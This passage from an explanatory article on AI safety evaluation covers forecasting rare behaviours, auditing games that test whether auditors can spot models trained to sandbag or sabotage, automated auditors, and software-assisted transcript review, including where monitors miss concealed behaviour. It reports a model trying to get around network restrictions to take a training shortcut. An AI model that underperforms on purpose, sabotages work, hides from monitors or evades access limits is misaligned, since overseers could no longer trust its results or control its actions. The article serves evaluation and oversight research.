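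Forecasts across that wider range were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. These tests looked for one exact sentence, so many of the true probabilities were tiny, and a huge relative error could be a small absolute one. For safety, an underestimate is the worse mistake. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

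In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers and counted those that contained a key piece of dangerous information. The average error in this test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of prompt after release as testers did before it. That assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model's refusals or users find new uses for the model. The method also requires the ten highest scores to be in the regular tail, which a small test set may not reach. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, but going from a few thousand tests to a chatbot's billions of requests would mean extrapolating much further.

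Someone also has to decide which behaviour to measure. The method could have helped OpenAI estimate how often GPT-4o would flatter users in harmful ways, but only if OpenAI had already built a test for flattery.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers have also planted flaws in whole models to see whether auditors can find them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this with models that hide their abilities during tests, which is called sandbagging. One team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team of three or four had to identify which ones did. Marks and colleagues had run a similar game earlier in 2025, but Taylor and colleagues let the first team build harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

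The auditors had 160 person-hours, or roughly a working week each. They could question the five models, read transcripts and examine internal activity, but they judged only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers, which can bring out hidden ability. This exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still got only two of the five right, so at least two of the harmless models must have counted against them again. A week of expert work had given them no visible advantage over guessing, but five models are too few to show that they were worse than guessing. Someone flipping a coin would get one or none right 19% of the time.

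*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes one person who did far better in two hours. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits studied the results. He judged all five models correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by random guessing.

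Concealment is the most likely reason for the difference. Anthropic's saboteurs weren't trained to hide from auditors, and some stated their intentions outright. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models imitated a weaker model, so their poor results looked like honest mistakes. But the auditors also used different methods and looked for different flaws, so two games aren't enough to prove that concealment was the reason. They do show that the hours spent on an audit are, on their own, a poor guide to how thorough it was.

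Researchers can run many more audits if software does the searching. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator question each one 16 times. The investigator included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 35.5% of the time when it used ordinary chat, and 58% of the time when it used a tool that tried many varied prompts at once. The tool helped much less with the models that were hardest to audit.

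The kind of conversation used in testing can greatly affect whether testers find a flaw, and the best kind depends on the flaw. One of the planted behaviours was deferring to users, which is closely related to sycophancy. The investigator found this behaviour in only 17 of 64 attempts with ordinary chat, but in 41 of 64 when it could read summaries of longer conversations from another automated tester. The same summaries made it worse at finding a behaviour related to animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60) and slightly worse overall.

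### Reading transcripts with software

The researcher who caught the three saboteurs couldn't have read all 2,100 transcripts in two hours, which allows about 3.4 seconds for each. Software scored and summarised them, and he read some of the highest-scoring ones. The software's overall report and average scores alone would have exposed only one of the three.

The software's summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the flags disappeared when it combined thousands of summaries into a report. Averaging scores also hides rare cases. If 10 transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04. Sorting by score puts those 10 transcripts at the top of the list, which is why reading the extremes worked.

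In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe current practice at several government institutes and research groups. They advise reading some transcripts before automating anything. The sample should include very long and very short runs, surprising successes, near misses and extra examples of any rare but important category. In their example, models did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity exercises. When they read the failures by hand, they found that some models had refused to carry out key steps, so the scores understated their ability.

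The researchers then counted refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search found a few, but when the researchers reread the transcripts, they found refusals that used different words. A language model can recognise more of these, but its mistakes are harder to predict. *Transect* (2026) describes software that uses fixed rules for what it can extract directly from the record and language models for what takes judgment. The software links each result to the attempt it came from, so that a person can check it.

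Anthropic worked on a much larger scale with Claude Mythos Preview. Software summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from training and rated how surprising or worrying each one was. Several researchers reviewed summaries and related transcripts. This showed that in about 0.05% of training episodes, the model had tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would let it take a shortcut. Experts spent many hundreds of hours on the whole assessment and read hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves.

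People still have to sort the software's false alarms from the real cases. Suppose 300,000 transcripts include 150 real cases (0.05%), and the software flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Reviewers would receive more than 3,100 flagged transcripts, of which 135, or about one in 23, would be real cases. Real cases would still be rare enough for the prevalence effect to set in, so reviewers may begin to dismiss them along with the false alarms.

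An automated search that finds no problems is also limited by what the software can detect. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search over 2,700 transcripts from its past tests for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and found no model reasoning openly about it. Even if the monitor catches every case of such reasoning, a rate of up to about one in 900 transcripts is still plausible. The institute acknowledges that models could be sandbagging in ways its monitor can't detect, and searching more transcripts with the same monitor wouldn't reveal those cases.
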